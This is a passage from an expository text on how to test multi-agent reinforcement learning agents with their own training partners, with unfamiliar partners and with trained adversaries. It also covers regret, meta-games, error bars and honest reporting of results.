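The agent gets its lowest payoff with the partner who blocks the stove, but no cook could have done better with that partner. Its regret is largest with the partner who takes an unfamiliar route, because there the agent could learn to do better. But calculating regret requires a best response to every partner, which usually means another training run for each. Some regret is also unavoidable when the agent doesn't know its partner in advance. In the matching game, an agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 0.5 with a partner who always plays A and 0.5 with one who always plays B, and no policy has a lower maximum regret across the two.

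The tester can also limit the sabotage, for example by allowing only one agent in a team of ten to turn hostile. The other nine can then work around it, and their score measures how well they do.

In mixed-motive games, the most harmful co-player may not be the most selfish one. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a selfish co-player paired with a risk-taker would also take the risk, because this earns it 4 instead of 3. A saboteur would play safe, accepting the lower payoff to leave the risk-taker with −5. Testers can train one adversary to minimise the agent's payoff and another to maximise its own payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained the second kind, a selfish learner, in Coins.

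### Training an adversary

Searching for a harmful co-player is much easier once the tested policy is frozen. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write the change as

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ and the tested agent (the "victim") takes action $a_\nu$. The victim's actions come from its frozen policy $\pi_\nu$, so the victim becomes part of the adversary's environment. This makes the two-player game a single-agent learning problem, which standard algorithms can handle. The adversary has to play against the victim many times but doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network.

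The full procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy under test.
2. Train a new co-player from scratch, with the negative of the tested agent's payoff as its reward, until its results stop improving.
3. Repeat the training from several seeds.
4. Test the agent with every adversary, and with any existing co-players that belong to the permitted class, and report the most damaging one.

The last step introduces a small bias, because the adversary that looks most damaging may just have been lucky. Suppose five adversaries each have a true win rate of 50%. If each plays 100 games, the highest observed win rate among the five will average about 56%. With 1,000 games each, it will average about 52%. The tester can remove the bias by running the chosen adversary in new games and reporting only those results.

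These searches may take less computation than researchers expect, which would weaken one reason for omitting them from large benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used to train the victims. This doesn't include tuning the attack, for which they tried 100 random combinations of settings and adjusted some by hand.

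### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

The definition of exploitability uses the best possible opponent, but training finds some opponent $\hat\sigma$ that may be worse. Its result can only be too low:

$$U_2(\pi_1, \hat\sigma) - v_2 \;\le\; \max_{\sigma} U_2(\pi_1, \sigma) - v_2$$

Against the player who throws rock half the time, an adversary that learns to throw paper wins the full 0.25 per round. If it gets stuck on rock, it averages 0, and the player looks unexploitable. If it gets stuck on scissors, it loses 0.25 per round, but this doesn't mean the player is better than optimal. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can also fail because the search was poor.

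This happened when Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for a sumo game between simulated humanoid robots. The adversaries won 62% of games against one victim and 45% against another. In both cases, an ordinary opponent trained by other researchers won more often, so the search had missed a better response. The tester should therefore include existing co-players in the last step.

Using more seeds helps, but may still not reveal a weakness. If each training run has a 20% chance of finding it, five runs will all miss it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

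Poker researchers have studied this problem for longer, since a full game of poker is too large for an exact calculation. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit Texas hold'em, describes two approximations. Local best response considers only the next action, picking the one with the highest expected payoff assuming neither player bets again in the hand. This takes little compute, but it requires knowing the tested agent's strategy and can miss any plan that takes several moves. The other method freezes the tested agent, trains a deep reinforcement learning agent against it, and estimates exploitability from their matches.

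*Approximate Exploitability* (2022) combines this kind of training with search, so the adversary considers possible continuations before it moves. The method, ISMCTS-BR, does not rely on knowledge of poker. Its creators used it in several zero-sum games, including against agents based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

Exploitability figures from different methods or training budgets are not directly comparable, because a better search usually finds a higher value. An agent with an exploitability of 0.1 may be more robust than one with 0.3, or it may have been tested against a weaker attacker.

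### Adversaries that win without playing well

The victims in Gleave and colleagues' experiments had trained against many older versions of their opponents and beat a range of normal opponents, so they were not obviously fragile. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the trained adversary won 86%.

The adversary managed this without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, which could observe the position of its opponent's joints, began to act badly. Gleave and colleagues confirmed the cause by testing a "masked" runner that always received the same typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one:

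| | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Masking the opponent from the runner's view made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. These players also cannot be ranked from best to worst, since the masked runner easily beats the adversary that beats the normal runner.

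Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent could beat the runner by playing it against one that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of games. Strange behaviour harmed the runner only when an algorithm had optimised it. In a penalty shootout, though, the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so some victims had more ordinary weaknesses too.

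In the sumo game, an adversary loses if it falls over, so it could not use the same strategy. Against one victim, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and the victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the adversary averages at least 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Sumo is symmetric, so two optimal players would each average 0. The victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.76 out of a maximum of 1.

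*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) extended these attacks to Go programs that play better than people. Together with the robot results, this is strong evidence that an agent that does well against good opponents can still lose to one trained to exploit its policy.

One defence is to train the victim against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues found that this protected the victim against that adversary, but when they repeated the attack, a new adversary beat the retrained victim by physically interfering with it instead of confusing it from a distance. They suggest that further rounds of attack and retraining might protect against a wider range of attacks. A tester who reused the old adversary after the first round would have wrongly concluded that the victim was secure, so testers need to search for new adversaries after each round of retraining.

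### Hostile opponents and hostile teammates

M3DDPG, a training algorithm by Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, builds the worst case into training. While updating agent $i$, it shifts every other agent's action in the direction that most reduces agent $i$'s estimated future reward $Q_i$:

$$\hat\epsilon_j = -\alpha \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

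$x$ describes the current situation, $a_j$ is agent $j$'s action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. The agent then learns to do well despite the altered actions.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested the result in four games in which a team faces one opponent with its own goal. In one game, the opponent is an eavesdropper that tries to read a coded message. The researchers froze the team and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise the team's reward. In all four games, agents trained with M3DDPG kept a higher reward than agents trained with MADDPG, the algorithm that M3DDPG extends. The researchers acknowledge that a single small shift explores only actions close to the original ones, so an opponent with a drastically different strategy might still do serious damage.

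The test also left the teammates as they were in training. Phan and colleagues studied what happens when teammates turn hostile, and M3DDPG did much worse in their results. They also contrasted ideal-case, cooperation and worst-case performance. They credited these measures to earlier work, including Crandall and Goodrich (2005) and Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), and said that deep multi-agent research widely neglects them in favour of the ideal case.

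Phan and colleagues prepared a fixed set of test teammates before training the agents they wanted to compare. In ten test cases, unfamiliar cooperative agents replaced half of the team. In another thirty, saboteurs made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the team, with ten cases for each proportion. The worst-case score is the lowest result across all these cases, with each result divided by the number of original agents left so that small groups aren't penalised for their size.

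The paper's own algorithm, RADAR, trains a team against saboteurs whose number varies at random. On two kinds of task, a hunt for prey on a grid and the factory, RADAR had clearly the best worst-case score in every setting except the smallest hunt, where ordinary cooperative methods did about as well. The ordinary methods usually scored slightly higher than RADAR with unfamiliar cooperative teammates. M3DDPG came last on both measures in every setting.

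This contradicts M3DDPG's earlier success less than it seems to, because Li, Wu and colleagues tested it against a hostile opponent, while Phan and colleagues replaced teammates that the agents needed. Phan and colleagues also blame the training method, which treats every agent as if it were alone among enemies. If the task is too hard for one agent, that agent gets few rewards and has little to learn from. A version of RADAR with a single cooperative agent supports this explanation. It improved fastest at first, but its performance in the factory declined as the saboteurs learned to stall the lone agent.

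Ordinary methods had especially poor worst-case scores in the factory with 16 agents, compared with the version with four, even though more agents could compensate for a failure. By contrast, larger teams lost less in the StarCraft tests of mixed teams, but the newcomers there were unfamiliar rather than hostile.

Using a fixed set of saboteurs makes comparisons fair and takes little compute, and Phan and colleagues could run the whole set after every ten training episodes. But none of the saboteurs had trained against the particular team under test, so a tailored attack might have done more damage. Phan and colleagues also created the test agents with versions of RADAR, which may have given RADAR an advantage.

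### When nobody knows which teammate has failed

Later work uses tailored attacks but limits the number of hostile agents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, assume that at most one agent per episode is hostile and that its teammates aren't told which one. They argue that preparing for everyone to be hostile makes agents too cautious, because an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team. Their agents use what they observe to estimate whether each teammate is hostile, then cooperate with some and guard against others.

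For the test, they froze the team and trained an adversary to take over each member in turn, with five seeds for each member, so a team of four faced 20 attacks. In a StarCraft battle of four against three, teams trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG were easy to mislead. In one case the hostile agent walked away from the fight and two teammates followed it, leaving the last one to face three enemies. The new method came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three tasks, and did about as well as a standard method when no agent was hostile.

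That is the best evidence here that a team can be robust without becoming overly cautious. However, it covers only one hostile agent at a time, and Li, Guo and colleagues plot averages over the attacks with confidence intervals, so a single attack could have done much more damage than the average.

### Smaller disturbances

An even milder test lets agents behave normally most of the time. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, quadrotors, traffic lights and power grids. They disturbed what agents observed, what they did, or physical properties of the environment such as mass. For disturbed actions, the agent follows the policy

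$$\epsilon \hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$$

At each step, a disturbed agent takes an action from the disturbance policy $\hat\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$ and from its normal policy $\pi$ otherwise. In the tests, $\epsilon$ was 0.1 when all agents were disturbed and 0.2 when only one was. The disturbances ranged from random actions to learned attacks.

Agents that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to be robust when the disturbances did little damage, but this relationship weakened as the damage increased. A self-play score may therefore be a reasonable guide to how a team will handle small faults, but not serious ones.

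Robustness to disturbed actions did not generally carry over to disturbed observations, and robustness to small disturbances of every agent did not carry over to a larger disturbance of one. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. A single "robustness" score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the disturbance.

Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as an average over disturbances, so a team can score well and still do badly in the worst case. They measure resilience separately by stopping the disturbance and seeing how well the team recovers from the state it was left in. A team of quadrotors might fly steadily in noisy conditions but never regain its formation after a gust, or the reverse.

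They also report that better training settings raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because they chose the settings for each task that did best on the combined measures, and chose which version of each policy to save in a similar way. Using the same measures to choose settings and to report results makes the improvement look larger than it would in a new test.

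### Training for the worst mix of partners

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* limits the worst case in another way. Every partner comes from a prepared set, but the agent does not know how common each type will be. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

where $\beta(\sigma)$ is the share of partner $\sigma$ in the mix. For a finished policy, the worst mix consists entirely of the worst partner, so the test score is simply the agent's lowest average payoff with any of them. The mix matters more in training. The algorithm gradually makes partners more common if the agent does badly with them, and the agent adapts to the new mix. In the matching game with one partner who always plays A and one who always plays B, this process has a stable point where both are equally common and the agent tosses a coin.

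A second version of the method minimises the largest regret instead. The researchers compared both with self-play and with training on an equal mix of partners. They used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and a cooking game in which both cooks receive 20 for each soup. These are the results with unfamiliar partners:

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst | Cooking: largest regret |
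|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Largest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the cooking game, the agents trained to raise their worst payoff also had the highest average payoff. This held even with the training partners, where agents trained on an equal mix of partners should have had the advantage. The researchers suggest that a shifting mix of partners works like a curriculum and helps the agent learn faster. If so, the agents trained on an equal mix may not have learned the game as well. The result comes from only three seeds, and the unfamiliar cooks came from the same generator as the training partners, with a different seed.

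The Prisoner's Dilemma is a cleaner comparison because the researchers could calculate everything exactly. With the training partners, the equal mix averaged 8.54 and the worst-payoff method averaged 7.69, so preparing for the worst did lower the average with those partners.

The method also comes with a guarantee for new partners. If every new partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner, the worst payoff can fall by at most

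$$\frac{\epsilon\, T^2 \lVert\rho\rVert_\infty}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is the largest possible reward in one round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, $\epsilon$ was 0.5, $T$ was 3 and the largest reward was 5, so the worst payoff could fall by up to 11.25. But it was only 3 to begin with, and no payoff in this game is negative, so the guarantee rules out nothing. The worst payoff in the test actually stayed at 3.00, which is encouraging but doesn't follow from the theorem. Longer games make the bound even weaker, because it grows with the square of their length.

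### Do worst-case tests reward timid play?

The Prisoner's Dilemma results seem to support the common complaint that worst-case testing favours agents that expect the worst of every partner. The policy trained to maximise its worst-case payoff mostly defected. Its worst partner always defected, and by training only with that partner, the policy did not learn how to respond to a cooperator. This explains its regret of 9.00, which is nearly as high as self-play's.

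However, much of this timidity is unnecessary. In this version of the game, both players get 4 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. An agent could defect in the first round and keep defecting if its partner defected too. If its partner cooperated, the agent would cooperate in the second round and defect in the third. Against a constant defector, this agent gets a total of 3, the same as a player who always defects. Against anyone who cooperates in the first round, it earns 5 immediately, so its total will be above 3 even if its partner defects in the second round.

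Against Tit-for-Tat, the more flexible agent gets 5 + 0 + 5 = 10, while a constant defector gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. With a partner who always cooperates, the flexible agent gets 1 point less than the defector. Both policies have a worst-case score of 3, so an agent can achieve that score without playing timidly. Testers can tell the two policies apart by also reporting regret or the average payoff.

The complaint is stronger when the adversary is unrestricted. In the matching game, an unrestricted test ranks an agent that tosses a coin above one that has settled on A. Suppose instead that the test allows only a partner that has agreed on A but plays B by mistake with probability 0.2. The settled agent then gets 0.8 and the coin-tosser still gets 0.5, so this bounded test ranks the settled agent higher, as it would for any error rate below one half.

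A bound that seems mild can be severe in a long task. If one wrong action in 50 steps makes the agent fail, an error rate of 0.2 per step leaves it with a $0.8^{50}$ chance of success, or about 1 in 70,000. The tester should work out what a bound means for a whole episode before calling it realistic.

Whether an unrestricted adversary is realistic depends on who can practise against the agent. The limp opponent almost never beat the runner, which suggests that an ordinary breakdown would be harmless there and that only a deliberate attacker would find the posture that defeats the runner. A warehouse operator with no outsiders on site could reasonably test only for broken robots. A firm that sells driving or trading software cannot assume that outsiders have no access to it. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze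 it, which gives an attacker with access to a copy as much time as they like to find its weaknesses.

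## Running and reporting the three tests together

A researcher can run all three tests on the same frozen policies. The most important choices come before training, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever partners and reference values make the agent look good. For a two-player game, the full procedure is:

1. Describe who the agent will meet in use: copies from its own training run, other developers' agents, or people. Say whether they keep learning and whether anyone could practise against a copy of the agent.
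2. State whether the game is common-payoff, zero-sum or mixed-motive, and choose the reference values for judging the scores.
3. Choose the held-out co-players, and a separate set of co-players for tuning.
4. Train the agent from several seeds and freeze the policies.
5. Test each policy with its training partner, then with partners from other runs and the held-out co-players, and finally with adversaries trained against it.
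6. Report the results separately, giving the lowest scores as well as the averages.

The description in step 1 determines which results matter most. These are mainly the self-play results for the closed warehouse discussed earlier, and the worst-case results for trading software that outsiders can study.

### Reference values and held-out co-players

In zero-sum games, evaluators usually compare an agent's results with optimal play. In mixed-motive games, they usually use security values and a list of reasonable divisions. In common-payoff games, they usually use the payoff that a best response gets with the same partner.

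As with ZSC-Eval, the best response found in training may fall short of the true one. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, supplies an estimated best-response payoff for each of its test teammates. Most estimates come from agents that each trained with a single teammate. Agents trained with many teammates sometimes beat these estimates, so the researchers raised those estimates to the best result any agent had achieved. A score above 100% of the reference shows that the estimate is too low, but the error is easy to miss when scores stay below 100%. If the true best payoff is 200 and training finds only 150, an agent that earns 120 appears to reach 80% of the best when it reaches 60%.

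The researcher also needs to separate poor teamwork from a lack of basic ability. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores each AI model only on tasks that it can solve alone. It also runs each task with a scripted teammate that causes no trouble, and reports how far the score drops when the teammate causes trouble. In a game that can't be played alone, the self-play score is probably the nearest substitute for a solo score.

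The co-players used for tuning must be different from those in the final test. For most algorithms and tasks, *JaxAHT* tried 140 combinations of settings and chose the best one using validation teammates, which appeared in neither training nor the final test. If all 140 combinations were equally good and each measured score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Choosing the combination with the test teammates would have included that error in the published result.

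### What the tests cost

Ten training runs of a two-player game give 10 self-play pairings. They also give 10 × 9 = 90 cross-play pairings, because player 1 from run 3 with player 2 from run 7 is a different pair from player 1 from run 7 with player 2 from run 3. For the worst case, suppose the researcher trains three adversaries against each of the ten policies for player 1:

| Test | Pairings to simulate | Further training runs |
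|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10 | 0 |
| Cross-play | 90 | 0 |
| Worst case | 30 | 30 |

Attacking player 2's policies as well would double the last row.

Cross-play requires extra simulation but no extra training. At 320 episodes each, the 90 pairings take 28,800 episodes. This is less than half the 64,000 episodes that the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues already requires during ten training runs (32 episodes at each of 200 points per run).

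The time needed to train the adversaries is harder to predict. Wolski and colleagues needed up to 9 hours on a graphics processor to train one seed in the game Yokai. At that rate, ten runs would take 90 hours, and thirty adversaries would take another 270 if each needed as much training as the original agents. If each needed under 3% as much, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, all thirty together would need less training than one original run, not counting the search for good settings.

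So limited resources remain a plausible reason for omitting worst-case tests, but hardly for omitting cross-play. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is mainly about adapting simulated drivers to unfamiliar cities, yet it includes a full cross-play matrix for five seeds. Cross-play performance closely matched self-play, so a reader can rule out the common worry that agents trained this way perform well only with partners from their own training run.

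Training is also getting faster for some games. In a small grid game about gathering food, *JaxAHT* trained ten seeds of one algorithm in about 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 404 minutes for the older software on the same processor. Ten seeds took only about 50% longer than one. Much of the gain comes from running the game itself on the graphics processor, which isn't possible for every game.

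### Error bars when pairings share runs

As in the Yokai study, pairings that share a run are not independent, and the 90 cross-play scores come from only ten runs. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each run has a level of skill that varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and a pair's score is the sum of its two skill levels. Each score then has variance $2\sigma^2$. A researcher who treats the 90 scores as independent will calculate the variance of their average as

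$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{90} \approx 0.022\,\sigma^2$$

But the average score is really twice the average skill of the ten runs, so its variance is

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{10} = 0.4\,\sigma^2$$

The true variance is 18 times larger, so the error bar is about 4.2 times too narrow. The mistake is smaller if success depends on the combination of runs rather than on their individual skill. In the matching game, where two equally capable runs either share a convention or don't, the error bar is only about 1.4 times too narrow.

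*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) pairs each of five training runs of one agent with each of five runs of another, and plays 200 games with each of the 25 pairs. The paper calculates an interval from the 25 averages but warns that it may be too narrow because the pairs share models.

It is better to resample runs than pairings. The researcher draws ten runs at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They average the cross-play scores among the runs drawn, repeat the draw and the averaging several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data, so it needs no new games.

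When the same run appears twice in a draw, the researcher should leave out its pairing with itself, because that pairing gives a self-play score. About a tenth of the pairings in each draw are self-pairings. If self-play averages 10 and cross-play averages 4, including them would raise the cross-play estimate from 4 to 4.6.

Playing more games per pairing reduces the random variation in each pairing's results, but not the uncertainty about how other training runs would turn out. Resampling the original runs can't reveal behaviour that none of them learned. If one run in ten learns an incompatible convention, a researcher who trains ten runs has a 35% chance of never seeing it.

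*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) is a good model for this part of a report. It studies a two-team card game and bases its conclusions on separate training runs instead of many games by one selected policy. After analysing five seeds, the researchers trained five more under a preregistered plan and treated the new ones as their main evidence. They also report each seed's result, so readers can see whether one run is responsible for the average.

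### Treating training algorithms as strategies

A researcher comparing several training algorithms must also decide how much weight to give each opponent. Li and Wellman approach this by treating the choice of algorithm as a game, which they call a meta-game. Each player picks an algorithm and receives the average payoff of that algorithm's policies against those of the other player's algorithm.

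They train every algorithm from several seeds and simulate all the pairings once. For each algorithm, they then resample the seeds with replacement and average the stored payoffs, which gives a table with one row and one column per algorithm. They calculate their statistics from this table and repeat the resampling to see how much the statistics vary.

Their study covers 17 strategies, 14 that use learning and three simple scripts, with ten seeds each. They simulated 20,000 games for each pairing and resampled a million tables.

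The players negotiate over how to divide three kinds of goods. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, but each knows only its own valuations. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing. In one version they have up to ten rounds and there is no penalty for delay. In the other they have up to 30 rounds, but each round reduces the value of a deal by 6.5% and has a one-in-eight chance of ending the talks.

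Li and Wellman report three statistics. The uniform score is a strategy's average payoff when all opponents count equally. The other two use a mix of strategies that is an equilibrium of the meta-game. One is regret, which here compares a strategy's payoff against this mix with that of the best strategy in the table. The other, the bargaining score, is the product of the two sides' payoffs when a strategy meets the mix, so it is high only if both do well. These are some of the results for the version without a cost of delay:

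| Strategy | Regret | Uniform score | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 | 6.158 | 44.0 |
| G-Search | 0.010 | 6.215 | 44.3 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 | 42.0 |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 | 6.088 | 36.4 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.017 | 6.6 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.773 | 27.0 |

R-NaD and IDPPO are self-play training methods, and "G-Search" means the agent examines possible continuations before each move. Tough never accepts an offer and always demands as much as possible, while Soft accepts every offer.

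G-Search-IDPPO has a higher uniform score than R-NaD but more than ten times its regret. Li and Wellman explain that success against weak strategies can distort uniform scores. They consider regret better for identifying robust algorithms. The same four algorithms had the lowest regret, in the same order, in both versions of the game. Tough's own payoff is higher than Soft's, but its bargaining score is less than a quarter of Soft's, so a table of individual payoffs would not show how badly Tough's partners do.

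A method's ranking also depends on the rules of the game. FCP, which trains with partners of varied skill, tends to produce agents that agree readily. It ranked 14th by regret when delay carried no penalty and sixth when it did.

A meta-game can have several equilibria, and regret depends on which one the researcher uses. Li and Wellman choose the one that spreads probability most evenly over the strategies. They also acknowledge that a tester who expects opponents with particular flaws should measure performance against those opponents instead of regret.

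Regret compares a strategy only with the others in the table, so low regret isn't evidence of safety in the worst case. An algorithm's score against itself mixes self-play with cross-play. With ten seeds, about a fifth of the pairings behind that score in the resampled tables are between policies from the same run, and a researcher who wants a pure cross-play score has to remove them.

### Why one combined score misleads

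Averaging the three test scores gives the single number readers would often prefer, but it can hide differences that matter when choosing an agent. In the matching game, an agent that has settled on A scores 1, 0.5 and 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 on every test, so both average 0.5. Yet the settled agent is clearly the better choice for a closed team, while the coin-tosser is the better choice for a player who expects sabotage.

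*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar conflict between gaining from a correct belief about a co-player and losing from a wrong one. Its simplest example is Matching Pennies, in which the agent wins if the coins match. The agent has a prediction of its opponent's move. With probability $\lambda$ it plays the best response to that prediction, and otherwise it tosses a coin.

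Suppose the opponent always plays heads. If the agent predicts this correctly, it earns $\lambda$ on average, $1-\lambda$ less than the best possible payoff of 1. Li, Handina and colleagues call this shortfall the missed opportunity. If the agent wrongly predicts tails, it earns $-\lambda$ and falls short by $1+\lambda$, which they call the risk.

| Trust in the prediction ($\lambda$) | Payoff if correct | Payoff if wrong | Missed opportunity | Risk |
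|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Missed opportunity and risk add up to 2 whatever policy the agent uses. To miss at most $1-\lambda$ when the prediction of tails is correct, the agent must play tails with probability at least $(1+\lambda)/2$. If the opponent then plays heads, the agent earns at most $-\lambda$.

A combined score that gives correct and wrong predictions equal weight is 0 for every agent in the table, so it can't distinguish complete trust from complete caution. With other weights, the score depends mostly on the tester's guess about how often predictions are right. If predictions are right with probability $q$, the agent averages $\lambda(2q-1)$. Complete trust then averages 0.6 when $q$ is 0.8 and −0.4 when $q$ is 0.3, while complete caution averages 0 in both cases.

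The trade-off doesn't arise in every game. Li, Handina and colleagues simulated a range of games with two actions per player, and some showed no trade-off because one action was best whatever the opponent did. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting earns more whether or not the prediction is right. They did find a trade-off in a simulated contest between a ranger and poachers, based on the movements of 32 elephants in a national park in Zimbabwe. A researcher can't tell from a combined score whether their game has the trade-off.

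A firm that has to choose one agent can combine the three results using its own estimate of how often each situation will occur, but only if the published report gives them separately.

### Errors that a results table can reveal

Here is an invented table for a cooking agent with ten training runs. A more selective report could have left out some of these rows or the last column.

| Co-players | Mean payoff | Lowest payoff |
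|---|---|---|
| Own training partner | 200 | 190 |
| Earlier versions of that partner | 195 | 180 |
| Partners used to choose the settings | 170 | 140 |
| Fresh partners of the same kinds | 120 | 0 |
| Trained adversary | 60 | 45 |

The drop from 170 to 120 suggests that the researchers tuned the agent to particular partners. Readers could not have noticed this if the researchers had tested only with those partners. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* guards against this problem by publishing 160 of its tasks, keeping 80 private, and reporting each model's score on both sets. A much higher score on the public tasks would suggest tuning or contamination. Scores in a table with no fresh partners are probably too high, although the omission does not prove tuning.

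The score of 195 comes from copies counted as new partners. Saving four versions of each of five training partners produces 20 policies, but they may use only five conventions between them. Even partners from separate training runs can be too similar. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents with scripted partners and with unseen partners trained by reinforcement learning. On familiar kitchen layouts, the agents did moderately better with the trained partners than with the scripted ones, and the paper describes the trained partners as a milder test.

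A score close to self-play may mean that the partners are copies or that the agent is adaptable. The researcher can check by training a best response to each partner and testing it with all the others, as *JaxAHT* did with its test teammates. If one response does well with ten partners, those ten test much the same skill and should not count as ten separate successes.

The adversary is too weak, because it never pushes the payoff below 45, while one of the fresh partners reduced it to 0 without trying to do harm. If the permitted class of co-players includes that partner, the true worst case is 0 or lower. A worst-case score is therefore wrong if it is higher than another score in the table for the same policy and permitted class. Readers can spot this error without knowing how the researchers trained the adversary.

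Without such a contradiction, readers need to know how hard the researchers searched. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies attacks on what agents observe, not hostile co-players, but its precaution also applies here. The researchers repeated their attacks from five starting points and kept the worst result, because one random starting point can make an attack look too weak.

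The mean of 120 with fresh partners doesn't show that one pairing earned nothing. Averages hide failures in real results too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested single agents against 2,328 learned attackers and found that the agent ranked first by both mean and median sometimes failed catastrophically, while the most robust agent had no such failures. In the path-finding study, three seeds of one method had nearly equal average success under attack (94.6% to 95.1%), but their success in the worst test condition ranged from 72.5% to 84.2%.

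Reporting the minimum solves the problem but makes the result depend on a single pairing. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* also suggests averaging over a chosen share of the worst cases. Suppose one cook earns 80 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, and another earns 70 with all ten. The first has the higher mean, 72 against 70. Over each cook's worst fifth of partners, the first averages 40 and the second 70. The paper adds that judging agents only by their worst result can be too cautious when failures are not critical, which is another reason to report the mean alongside the worst-case result.
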